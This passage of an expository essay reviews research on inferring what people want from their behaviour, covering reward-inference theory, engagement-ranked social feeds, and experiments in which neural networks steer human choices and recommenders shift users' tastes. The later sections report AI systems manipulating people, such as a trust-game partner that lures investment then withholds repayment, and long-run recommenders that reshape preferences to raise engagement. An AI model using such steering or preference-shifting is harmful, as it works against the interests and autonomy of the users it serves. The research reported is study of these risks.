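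Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit. An exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption of rationality did better, even in the easier version where some rewards were known. Better neural networks might reduce these errors, but Shah and colleagues present them as a limit for the foreseeable future. Even the easier version would require someone to already know what the smoker wants in some situations.

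### When a small error stays small

No one will ever have a perfect model of human error, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferences about what people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation, but whose inferred rewards are so wrong that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof uses a hypothetical person who is biased at exactly the actions in the data and nowhere else, and Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to be like that.

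For the encouraging result, let θ* be the numbers that describe a person's true rewards and θ̃ the numbers that the observer infers. Let D be the average divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, a standard measure that is 0 when they match. Then on average

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)·D

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that raising the value of chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, so a typical error is at most about 0.2. Halving D halves this limit on the squared error, so the limit falls steadily as models of people improve.

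Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases. When the observer is wrong about how much a person discounts the future, the limit on D is proportional to the size of that mistake, but it can be very loose. With five available actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount rate of 0.90 and a real one of 0.89, the limit is about 9, which guarantees almost nothing.

Their experiments went better than that. In simulated mazes and a game about landing a spacecraft, the errors in the inferred rewards grew slowly as the simulated player became more biased. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. The observer had to infer the position of the landing pad that the players were aiming for. Its estimate steadily improved as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards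 the imitation of real players. The experimenters could check the estimate because they had placed the pad themselves. The estimate was also a single number, and they assumed that the data pointed to only one answer.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) drops those restrictions and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It works out exactly which errors each standard model tolerates. The assumption of perfect rationality tolerates none. The assumption of noisy rationality tolerates more. If the aim is only to learn which policies are best for the person, it is safe for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the aim is to rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong about β but about nothing else. The smoker does not meet even the looser condition, because on the compulsive account his most frequent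 action when alone is the wrong one.

Both versions of the aim also require the right discount rate and a correct account of how actions lead to outcomes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows there is no guarantee that small mistakes about these will do little harm, though Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2022 that the harm would be small. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the observer has the discount rate wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

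For example, suppose the observer assumes that the smoker values a reward one step away at 0.90 of its size. A penalty of 900 for entering the shop and a reward of 1,000 for leaving at the next step would then cancel out, as in potential shaping, so the observer can't use his behaviour to rule out this strange pair of wants. But if he discounts at 0.89, the pair would be worth −10 to him. An assistant that had wrongly included the pair would keep him out of the shop, because a loss of 10 outweighs a cigarette worth 2. With larger amounts, an even smaller error in the discount rate would cause the same problem.

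Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because a reward function multiplied by a tiny number lies very close to its own negative, even though the two reward opposite behaviour. They add that a unique best-fitting reward function rarely exists in practice, and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds.

The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward function and the worst case, so a single contrived pair of wants is enough to break a guarantee. Hong and colleagues consider a few unknown numbers and average over data sets. An observer who knows that a player wants to land on a pad, and is unsure only where the pad is, can tolerate a rough model of the player's mistakes. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate wants in advance could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true wants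 are still included, but in the smoker's case most of the difficulty is in choosing those candidates.

### Biases that reveal more than rational choice does

Human error can also help an observer infer what someone wants. In *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a simulated driver comes up behind slower traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges in the same way whether or not she cares much about speed, so an observer can't tell which is true from her behaviour. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't care. An observer who knows that she is short-sighted can therefore tell whether she likes speed.

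Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of bias in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible sets of rewards in each. The observer knew the exact bias and saw up to 30 actions at a time. At its most favourable setting, every bias except one based on loss aversion let the observer identify the rewards better than perfectly rational behaviour did. Over-optimism helped most. Many other settings made inference worse.

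The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the observer treated a biased person as noisily rational, its estimates of the person's rewards could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength still produced better estimates than assuming noisy rationality. That is encouraging for modelling real people, but all the people in this study were simulated. The reason, Chan and colleagues point out, is that scoring any inference about real people would require knowing their true rewards, which experimenters would have to infer using the same doubtful assumptions.

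Uncertainty can be informative in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how to infer the way people weigh one kind of mistake against another from yes-or-no decisions they make without all the facts. A doctor reveals nothing about this trade-off by treating patients who are obviously sick and sending home those who are obviously healthy. But if she starts treating once the chance of disease reaches 20%, she counts a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The paper proves that such trade-offs are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that they can remain identifiable even when the decision-maker isn't optimal.

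### Fitting preferences and errors together

Recent studies estimate preferences and errors jointly from larger sets of choices. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people choose between two ways of dividing payoffs between themselves and another player. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, giving 625 possible choices. The study compared 526 formulas for what people might value, with a noise term to allow for inconsistency. In the best formula, most people gave some weight to a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much to their own.

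Their work also shows that a good model of error is not enough if the list of possible wants is too short. Suppose a formula has a term for inequality but none for generosity. If a woman gives up money to help someone poorer, her choice can only be counted as a dislike of inequality. An experimenter could separate the two motives by letting her choose either 3 for each player or 3 for herself and 5 for the other. A generous person would choose the second option, and someone who dislikes inequality would choose the first. Without such choices, Stanley and colleagues warn, the estimates can be stable and still misleading, so repeating the measurement would give the same wrong answer.

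Experimenters can tell a language model what to prefer, then compare those instructions with the preferences they estimate from its choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three models written profiles describing what to care about. The 23 profiles with numerical targets gave different weights to the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs, and the environment. The models then played three games about sharing costs or resources. Abels and colleagues used the models' choices to estimate their preferences together with five sources of error: imprecise choice, discounting, planning only one step ahead, repeating the previous action, and random lapses.

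The estimates followed the intended preferences fairly closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the game. They differed clearly between strong priorities but were less accurate about the exact balance. For example, the average estimates were 0.47 and 0.48 for intended weights on money of one third and one half. When the instructions were to care only about the environment, the estimated weight was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

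The joint model also predicted choices in new scenarios better than simpler models did. But this doesn't show that better prediction brought better recovery of the intended preferences, because Abels and colleagues don't compare how closely the better and worse predictors matched those preferences. In one comparison, they fixed the preferences at their intended values and refitted only the errors. This version matched the intended preferences perfectly by construction, but it predicted new choices worse than the joint model, whose preferences could differ from the intended ones.

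There are two plausible explanations. The language models may not have fully adopted the preferences in their instructions, in which case the joint model was right to depart from them. Or the list of errors may have been incomplete, so that the joint model treated other kinds of mistakes as preferences. Preferences estimated from one game often matched those estimated from another about as well as the intended preferences did, which somewhat supports the first explanation. But a missing type of error that affected all the games could produce the same agreement. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

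They also ran the models without any instructions about what to value. In one-off questions about dividing money, all three models weighted their partner's payoff about as heavily as their own, but in the games the estimated weight was close to zero. Predictions based on the one-off answers underestimated how much the models would keep for themselves, even in final rounds, where planning ahead could make no difference.

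## Does engagement show what users want?

A video service records when each user arrives, what she watches and when she leaves. A long visit can mean that the videos were good or that the user had trouble stopping, just as a smoker's frequent purchases can mean that he likes cigarettes or that he can't resist them at the counter. Even so, if visits get longer after a change to the recommendations, the company will often conclude that users like the change.

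Kleinberg and colleagues compared platforms to a host refilling a bowl of potato chips. They built a model of both how long a user's visit lasts and how much the user benefits from it. The company in the model cares only about its users' welfare, so any harm it does them comes from misreading their behaviour.

### Two selves and one feed

In the model, a user watches items one after another. Each item appeals to her impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". When an item does appeal to her impulsive self, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to leave.

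The reflective self gains an average value v from each item while she is still interested. For each item she watches, she also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item she stays interested with probability q. Once she loses interest, further items are worth nothing to her, and she still gives up W for each one.

She is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and makes a net gain of v − W on each. After that she stays only while one item after another appeals to her impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and she loses W on each. So:

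expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected utility is negative. The table shows examples with W = 1.

| Content | p | q | v | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
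| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to stop | 5/6 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 | 3 |

Platforms usually test a change by giving it to some of their users and comparing them with the rest. A test might show that the average visit has grown from 5 videos to 6. If the new videos hold people's interest for longer, each visit is now worth 6 to the user instead of 5. If they are only harder to stop watching, each visit is worth 4. The test result is the same in both cases, so even a company that wants to help its users would adopt either change.

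Looking at every visit instead of the average doesn't help, because swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of visit lengths unchanged. With v = 4, for example, a user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gains 14 per visit, while one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 gains 2. Both users average 6 items per visit, and a visit of any given length is equally likely for either user.

If the company keeps making the original content more moreish, visits lengthen until p reaches 5/6, when the average visit is 10 items long and worth nothing to the user. Any further increase makes visiting a net loss for her, so she quits and her use drops to zero. The company would see a long run of successful tests, and then its heaviest users would delete their accounts.

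A video that is hard to stop watching may also be a better video, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose v = 2 + p. Utility then peaks at about 6.5 when p is 0.55, with visits of about 6 items. Up to that point, longer visits mean happier users. But visits are longest, at more than 14 items, when p is about 0.90, and by then utility has fallen to zero.

The padded content in the last row does not appeal to impulse. A user who wants to fix a tap might have to sit through a long series of videos when a short one would have been enough. She stays twice as long as she would with the original content and gets less out of it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises visit length is worse for users than some alternative, it is either more moreish or holds their interest for longer while giving less value per item. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items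 have about the same value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result possible.

Page layout can have similar effects. In a version of the model where the user picks from several suggested videos, if each suggestion independently has a 20% chance of tempting her, at least one of five will do so 67% of the time. More suggestions also give her reflective self a better choice. A company that tests different numbers of suggestions and picks the one that produces the longest visits will tend to show more than is best for her, though Kleinberg and colleagues found a case where it would show too few.

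### How a platform could tell the difference

Companies can ask users how satisfied they were with a visit. They get far fewer survey answers than clicks. These are too few to rank every video, but enough to check whether changes that lengthen visits also raise satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching.

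Some kinds of behaviour are also more informative than visit length. If visits are getting longer while fewer people come, the content may be getting more moreish, because people with better things to do will be the first to stay away. A suggested break lets the reflective self decide whether to continue, so users who are still interested will carry on, while those who are merely hooked will often leave. If automatic playback increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

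These methods infer what users want from behaviour alone, but only because the model already specifies which self controls which decision, so they don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. For example, the model assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If people open it out of habit while waiting for a bus, the number of visits partly measures temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that these inferences rest on the designer's understanding of how a feature affects people and can't come from the data alone. Their model also treats the user's tastes as fixed, so it leaves out any habit that forms through use.

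### Predicting one thing and hoping for another

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) argues that the same mistake occurs wherever developers train algorithms on human behaviour. In an inversion problem, the goal concerns a mental state, such as a preference or a judgement, but the data record only behaviour. Solving it means working backwards from the behaviour to the state that produced it.

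They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, but the commander wants to know how far away the nearest object is. Converting time to distance requires the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salt content. Without that physics, recording more echoes would not give the commander the distance. Similarly, more clicks can improve a forecast of clicks, but inferring preferences from them takes some psychology.

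What a radiologist says about an X-ray can differ from their expert opinion, just as clicks can differ from preferences. Developers usually train software that reads X-rays to predict what a radiologist said about each image, but hospitals want the expert opinion. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. After several clear X-rays in a row, they may also start to feel that an abnormal one is due. A program that predicts their statements perfectly will reproduce these errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no such program that allows for tiredness, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

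The radiologist's case is easier to judge than the user's in one way. Everyone agrees that the hospital wants the careful reading rather than the tired one, and the patient's later health may show which was right. With a social media feed, people can reasonably disagree about whether an impulsive click or a considered answer is the better guide to the user's interests, and no later event settles that disagreement.

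Agan and colleagues (2022) looked for the effects of unthinking behaviour in Facebook's main feed, in an audit that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe. The feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India. Both differences remained after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the posts. When asked, users valued posts from both groups of friends about equally.

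Two other findings suggest that much of the bias was automatic, although users may have hidden it when answering. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version of a recommender system, time pressure seemed to make people's choices more biased.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In 2023, Twitter's (now X's) ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying, retweeting and spending at least two minutes on it. In the company's experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a plain list of the latest tweets. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether people also wanted to see the tweets the algorithm selected.

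The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in one shuffled list. For each one, they reported the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

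The list of latest tweets matters because it helps separate the algorithm's effect from people's choice of whom to follow, which earlier studies often couldn't do. Someone who follows angry commentators has arguably asked for an angry feed. The separation is still incomplete, since an algorithm also influences whom people follow.

Milli and colleagues give the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the latest tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference that size would move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. The political tweets the algorithm selected were also more hostile to the other side (0.24) and left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents (0.17). Separate ratings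 of the tweets' tone and politics by the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Engagement therefore looks like a passable guide to what these users wanted to see in general, but a poor one for political content. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' view that how reliable engagement is depends on the type of content.

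Readers also felt angrier after reading the tweets the algorithm chose (0.27), but a little happier too (0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness and less anger, because platforms test their rankings partly on whether people come back. A hedonist would have to weigh the happiness against the anger to judge whether the algorithm was good for these users.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person by re-ranking the same tweets, about twenty in all, according to whether the person had said they wanted more like them, didn't, or were indifferent. The ten highest-ranked tweets were happier than the algorithm's choices, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile. The new feed necessarily suits people's stated preferences better, because it was ranked using those preferences, so the informative result is how its content changed. A working platform would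 also have to predict most of the answers, which is harder than using known ones.

The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. On Facebook, by contrast, Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference increased exposure to friends of other races and religions. Favouring one's own party may be a considered preference as well as a reflex. The drop in opponents' tweets could also come from the small pool of tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. People might welcome polite tweets from the other side if the pool contained any. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they got a much less hostile feed without showing people more tweets from their own side.

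Economists often distrust stated preferences because people may give answers that flatter themselves or please the researcher, and then act differently. A participant who enjoys political fights might say she would rather not see them because she thinks she shouldn't want to. But if participants had mainly been trying to look reasonable, they would probably also have rejected attacks on their opponents, and on the whole they didn't. This is some evidence against the objection, unless they thought such attacks were respectable.

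### Why people reply to posts they dislike

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared what X promotes with what people say matters to them in life. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements identified the values expressed in posts.

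X has a "Following" feed of posts from accounts the user has chosen, and a "For You" feed, which the algorithm ranks. Epstein and colleagues measured which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in "For You". They then compared each user's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking in the posts, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

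The posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted slightly opposed theirs, at −0.15. It favoured posts about tradition, security and obeying rules over posts about caring and concern for others. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the figure was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20), but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). Both groups thought the algorithm suited their values better than it did.

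These correlations are weak. The promotion scores also seem to come from an analysis that pools users. If so, they describe what the algorithm promotes overall better than what it has learned about any one person. An algorithm that generally promotes tradition and security would suit some users better than others, even if it made no mistakes about anyone's behaviour.

The engagement data suggest how an algorithm could misread users. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the action. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Replies made up just 6.8% of engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a Democrat argues with a post that offends her, the algorithm may treat her reply as a sign of interest and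 show her more such posts, which could prompt her to reply again.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the institute that helped to fund the study, states the finding too broadly by describing users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most of the engagement was likes and reposts, which users were more likely to give to content they agreed with. The evidence on replies is also thin, because only about 65 of the 961 likes, reposts and replies recorded from 149 people were replies. Epstein and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test.

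Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the study some support in a post that appears in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier confirmed that angry replies had caused people to see more of the same content, and said that predicting replies contributed most to the problem. According to Bier, in July 2026 X multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts from friends, which cut "ragebait" about tenfold. Bier gave no data for this. Replies to friends are usually conversation, so they are less likely to be arguments than replies to strangers. If Bier is right, X improved its feed just by making a better assumption about why people reply, without new information about what users want.

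### What happens when the feed changes

Outside researchers can rarely change how a large platform ranks posts, but Bluesky, a smaller service, lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment run there by a team led by William Brady. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, as large platforms do. Another showed the latest posts first. The third gave less weight to toxic posts and to people who post constantly, and more weight to posts likely to start a constructive conversation.

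Ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the latest-first feed. Users of the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. After the election, people with the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so their results are stronger evidence about cause than those from the studies of Twitter and X.

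But the engagement feed, which chose content for its predicted engagement, did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so the experiment can't show how an increase in engagement affects users. It does show that a platform can remove much of the outrage and leave people at least as satisfied. Bluesky's users lean left, and results might differ on other services.

A more drastic change is to stop using social media altogether. If people use it because it serves their interests, stopping should leave them worse off. Kleinberg and Mullainathan write that people in randomised experiments were happier after disconnecting, and cite Tromholt (2016) and *Digital Addiction* (2022) by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same two studies more cautiously, saying that people did not appear less happy and some appeared happier. Even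 the cautious version counts against the idea that heavy use shows great benefit. This evidence matters most to a hedonist, though, since people may also use social media to follow the news or keep in touch with relatives, whether or not this makes them happy.

Kleinberg and colleagues also cite *Digital Addiction* as evidence that social media users have problems with self-control, and that habit may be a major reason they use it more than they want to. People who set time limits or add breaks to their own feeds provide similar evidence, like the smokers who look for devices to control themselves. If more people add breaks as a platform increases engagement, the increase is probably against their interests.

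### When people enjoy what they would rather not want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues compared two recommender systems that differed only in what they predicted. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They also recorded whether people were inclined to read each article now or save it for later. Using the responses to 42 of the articles, they trained one model to predict people's actual wants for the other ten and another to predict their ideal wants.

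In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 articles and received a recommendation from one of the models, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. Of those given a recommendation by the model of actual wants, 52% chose to read the article, compared with 40% for the model of ideal wants. All participants then read their recommended article, whatever they had chosen. On a seven-point scale, people given the "actual" recommendation enjoyed the article more (4.02 against 3.52), but people given the "ideal" one felt more strongly that reading it had left them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and that their time was well spent (4.26 against 3.87). The "ideal" group was also willing to pay more for the service and slightly more inclined to use it again.

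A hedonist who counts only the experience of reading would choose the "actual" recommendations, since people enjoyed them more. Someone who puts reflective preferences first would choose the "ideal" ones. The benefits of the "ideal" recommendations are also self-reported, and someone who has just read advice about personal finance may say she is better off because she feels she should be. But when asked a hypothetical question, people also said they would pay a little more for the "ideal" recommendations.

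The "actual" recommendations did far better than the random ones, beating them on every measure, including whether people felt better off. So a platform that ignored engagement entirely would probably serve its users worse. Most critics accept this and want platforms to give more weight to stated preferences without discarding engagement data. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. If so, a company that measured engagement over months instead of minutes might find that engagement conflicts less with what users say they want.

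Khambatta and colleagues' two models used the same responses to the same 42 articles. Those responses contained usable information about people's ideals as well as their impulses, even though participants in the main experiment received recommendations without having to state their ideals. The researchers could extract that information because the first 898 people had told them what they would ideally want to read. A company that trains its models only to predict clicks has no such answers to learn from.

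## Can a system steer people without a model of what they want?

A company that learns only from clicks can still change what its users do. The corner shop, for example, can learn which text messages bring the smoker back to the counter without learning whether he is glad he came. Laboratory experiments are a good way to test how much a program can steer people with such limited information, because the experimenters decide exactly what it can learn about them.

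### Steering in the laboratory

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained one neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task and another to change them. The predictor was a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of past events in a small set of numbers. On each trial it took in the person's last choice, any reward that followed and what was now on the screen. It then gave a probability for each possible next choice. Training raised the probabilities it gave to the choices people had made.

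The steering network controlled the rewards or what appeared on the screen, and it scored points when the person's behaviour met a goal the experimenters had set. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it by automated trial and error to score as many points as possible over the whole task. This training takes far more rounds than volunteers could play, so they used the predictor in place of people. They then tested the network on new people recruited online.

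In one task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and a square on the right. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before every choice, the steering network decided whether each square would pay, and over the whole task it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Anyone who always chose the same square would have won 25 cents, whichever square it was. Even so, the 157 participants chose the network's target square 70% of the time.

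The network did this by rewarding people for choosing the target until they settled on it, then placing the other square's rewards on trials when they were unlikely to choose it. In simulations, it used a subtler version for people who liked to switch. These people usually went back to the target after trying the other square and winning nothing, so the network put a reward on the other square at that point, when they would miss it.

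The predictor had learned from 484 people who did the task without any steering. It had a record of what people chose after seeing a smiley face, but it wasn't given the information that people like smiley faces or that each one was worth a cent. Its running summary may well contain something like an estimate of how good each square currently seems to the person, since that would help to predict the next choice, but the experiments don't test for this. The experimenters also used the most important fact about what participants wanted when they chose a reward that people would work for. So the result shows that steering needs no information about whether the target is good for the person, but it doesn't show that the predictor had no information about what the person wanted.

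Dezfouli and colleagues also used the method on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value and tends to pick the option with the higher estimate. These two estimates are the nearest thing Q-learning has to wants, and anyone can read them. The steering network never received them directly and wasn't designed for Q-learning, but it still got the algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time. Earlier researchers had done about as well by exploiting their knowledge of the algorithm.

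The steering network did need a good model of how the person or algorithm it was steering behaves. The version trained on people got Q-learning to choose the target only 55% of the time, and the version trained on Q-learning got simulated people to choose it only 58% of the time.

Steering can also work without any information about the individual. In another task, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appeared on 10% of 350 trials. The steering network could choose only which trials showed the rare shape, and it had no information about how the current person was responding. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the earlier data had made more mistakes. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.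 The difference is small in absolute terms, but it is an increase of almost a quarter.

The remaining task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and chose how much to give a partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner returned as much of it as they liked. The steering network played the partner, in two versions trained against the same predictor. One version was scored on its own earnings. It repaid generously at first, which encouraged people to invest more, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The other version was scored on how close the two players' total earnings were. If a person invested 10 units, for example, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, so each player ended the round with about 20.

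The selfish version earned significantly more than the fair one, and the fair one left a smaller gap between the players. Both used the same knowledge of how people react to repayment. The experimenters' choice of score determined whether that knowledge was used for or against the players, which is a very simple case of separability in use.

A later analysis, *Attractor Inversion* by George, Iyer and colleagues, suggests that some people are much easier to steer than others. It studied the two-choice task and the space-bar task with a predictor that keeps a running summary of only four numbers. Steering changed where a person's leaning would settle after a long run of unrewarded choices, from a slight lean one way to a stronger lean the other way. How far a person would move was partly predictable from their behaviour before steering (correlation −0.60), and the 36% who resisted had been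 nearly indifferent between the options.

George and colleagues propose auditing platforms by fitting a small model to each user's activity log and flagging users whose settling point drifts outside the normal range. An auditor could do this without knowing what anyone wants. But the audit would not distinguish a teacher who gradually got a pupil interested in chess from a casino that got a customer hooked on slot machines.

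### Why it can pay to change what people want

The participants in these experiments presumably wanted their cents just as much at the end as at the start. A recommender system that interacts with the same person for months can also change what she wants, an effect called preference shift.

Suppose a video service suggests ten videos a day to a viewer with broad tastes, and she watches three. If she became a devoted fan of one kind of video, she would watch six. Turning her into a fan takes a week of suggestions that mostly bore her, during which she watches only one a day. The service loses 14 views that week, so a system scored on each day's views would leave her tastes alone. But over 30 days, her existing tastes would produce 90 views, while a week of persuasion followed by 23 days as a fan would produce 145. A system scored on the month's total will therefore favour changing her tastes,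 if it discovers how. Nobody has to program it to do this, because the extra views already count towards its score.

Some tastes produce more engagement because the service has more videos to suit them, because they are stronger and so bring more clicks, or because they make people more predictable. David Krueger and colleagues wrote in 2020 about hidden incentives for systems to change users' tastes, and in 2021 Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh described the problem in recommender systems as "user tampering". One proposed remedy was to keep systems myopic, so that each suggestion earns credit only for the user's immediate response. These early studies had to rely entirely on assumptions about how users' preferences change.

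In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to learn this from users' choices instead. They used simulated users because checking the method requires knowing users' real preferences. Each user's taste was a point on a circle, and videos closer to that point appealed more to that user. Users chose by the noisy-rationality rule, so they usually picked the video that appealed most but sometimes picked another.

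Users' tastes also changed, based on a model from economics in which people drift towards whatever tastes they expect the service to satisfy, while giving some weight to the tastes they already have. Carroll and colleagues designed the users to choose less randomly when their tastes were in certain parts of the circle, which made them easier to engage. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by shifting their tastes to those parts.

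In a simulation, a recommender that maximised long-run engagement moved almost everyone's tastes into one region, far from where they had started. A myopic recommender, which only showed people what they would click on next, moved tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, even though it had no incentive to plan a shift. This suggests that making recommenders myopic would not fully solve the problem. The long-run recommender's incentive to shift tastes was built into the simulation, so the result shows that such systems can do this, but not how often real ones do.

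### What it takes to measure the change

To detect such shifts before releasing a new recommender, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen. They built the network to estimate a user's current tastes from her history, then apply a fixed choice rule that turned those tastes into probabilities for her next choice. Training compared only these probabilities with what she actually chose. After training on 7,500 histories of ten choices each, the network could simulate how people's tastes would develop under a recommender that none of them had used.

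A company can't tell from a forecast of changed tastes whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues address this by defining "safe shifts", changes that they are willing to trust, and treating large departures from them as suspicious. One baseline is no change. Another is the "natural" change. Ideally, this would be how someone's tastes would develop if she knew about all the available content and could take it in. Since nobody can do this, they instead use the change that occurs when the suggestions are random.

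They then ask how much a user would have valued the videos she chose if she still had her initial tastes, or if her tastes had developed naturally. The table gives the totals. "Penalised" recommenders were rewarded for doing well on all three measures, and the others only for engagement.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
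| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender produced the most engagement, but with videos to which its users would originally have given a slightly negative value. The penalised version did far better by both sets of safe tastes, as expected, since those were part of its score. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-run version, which few companies would consider small.

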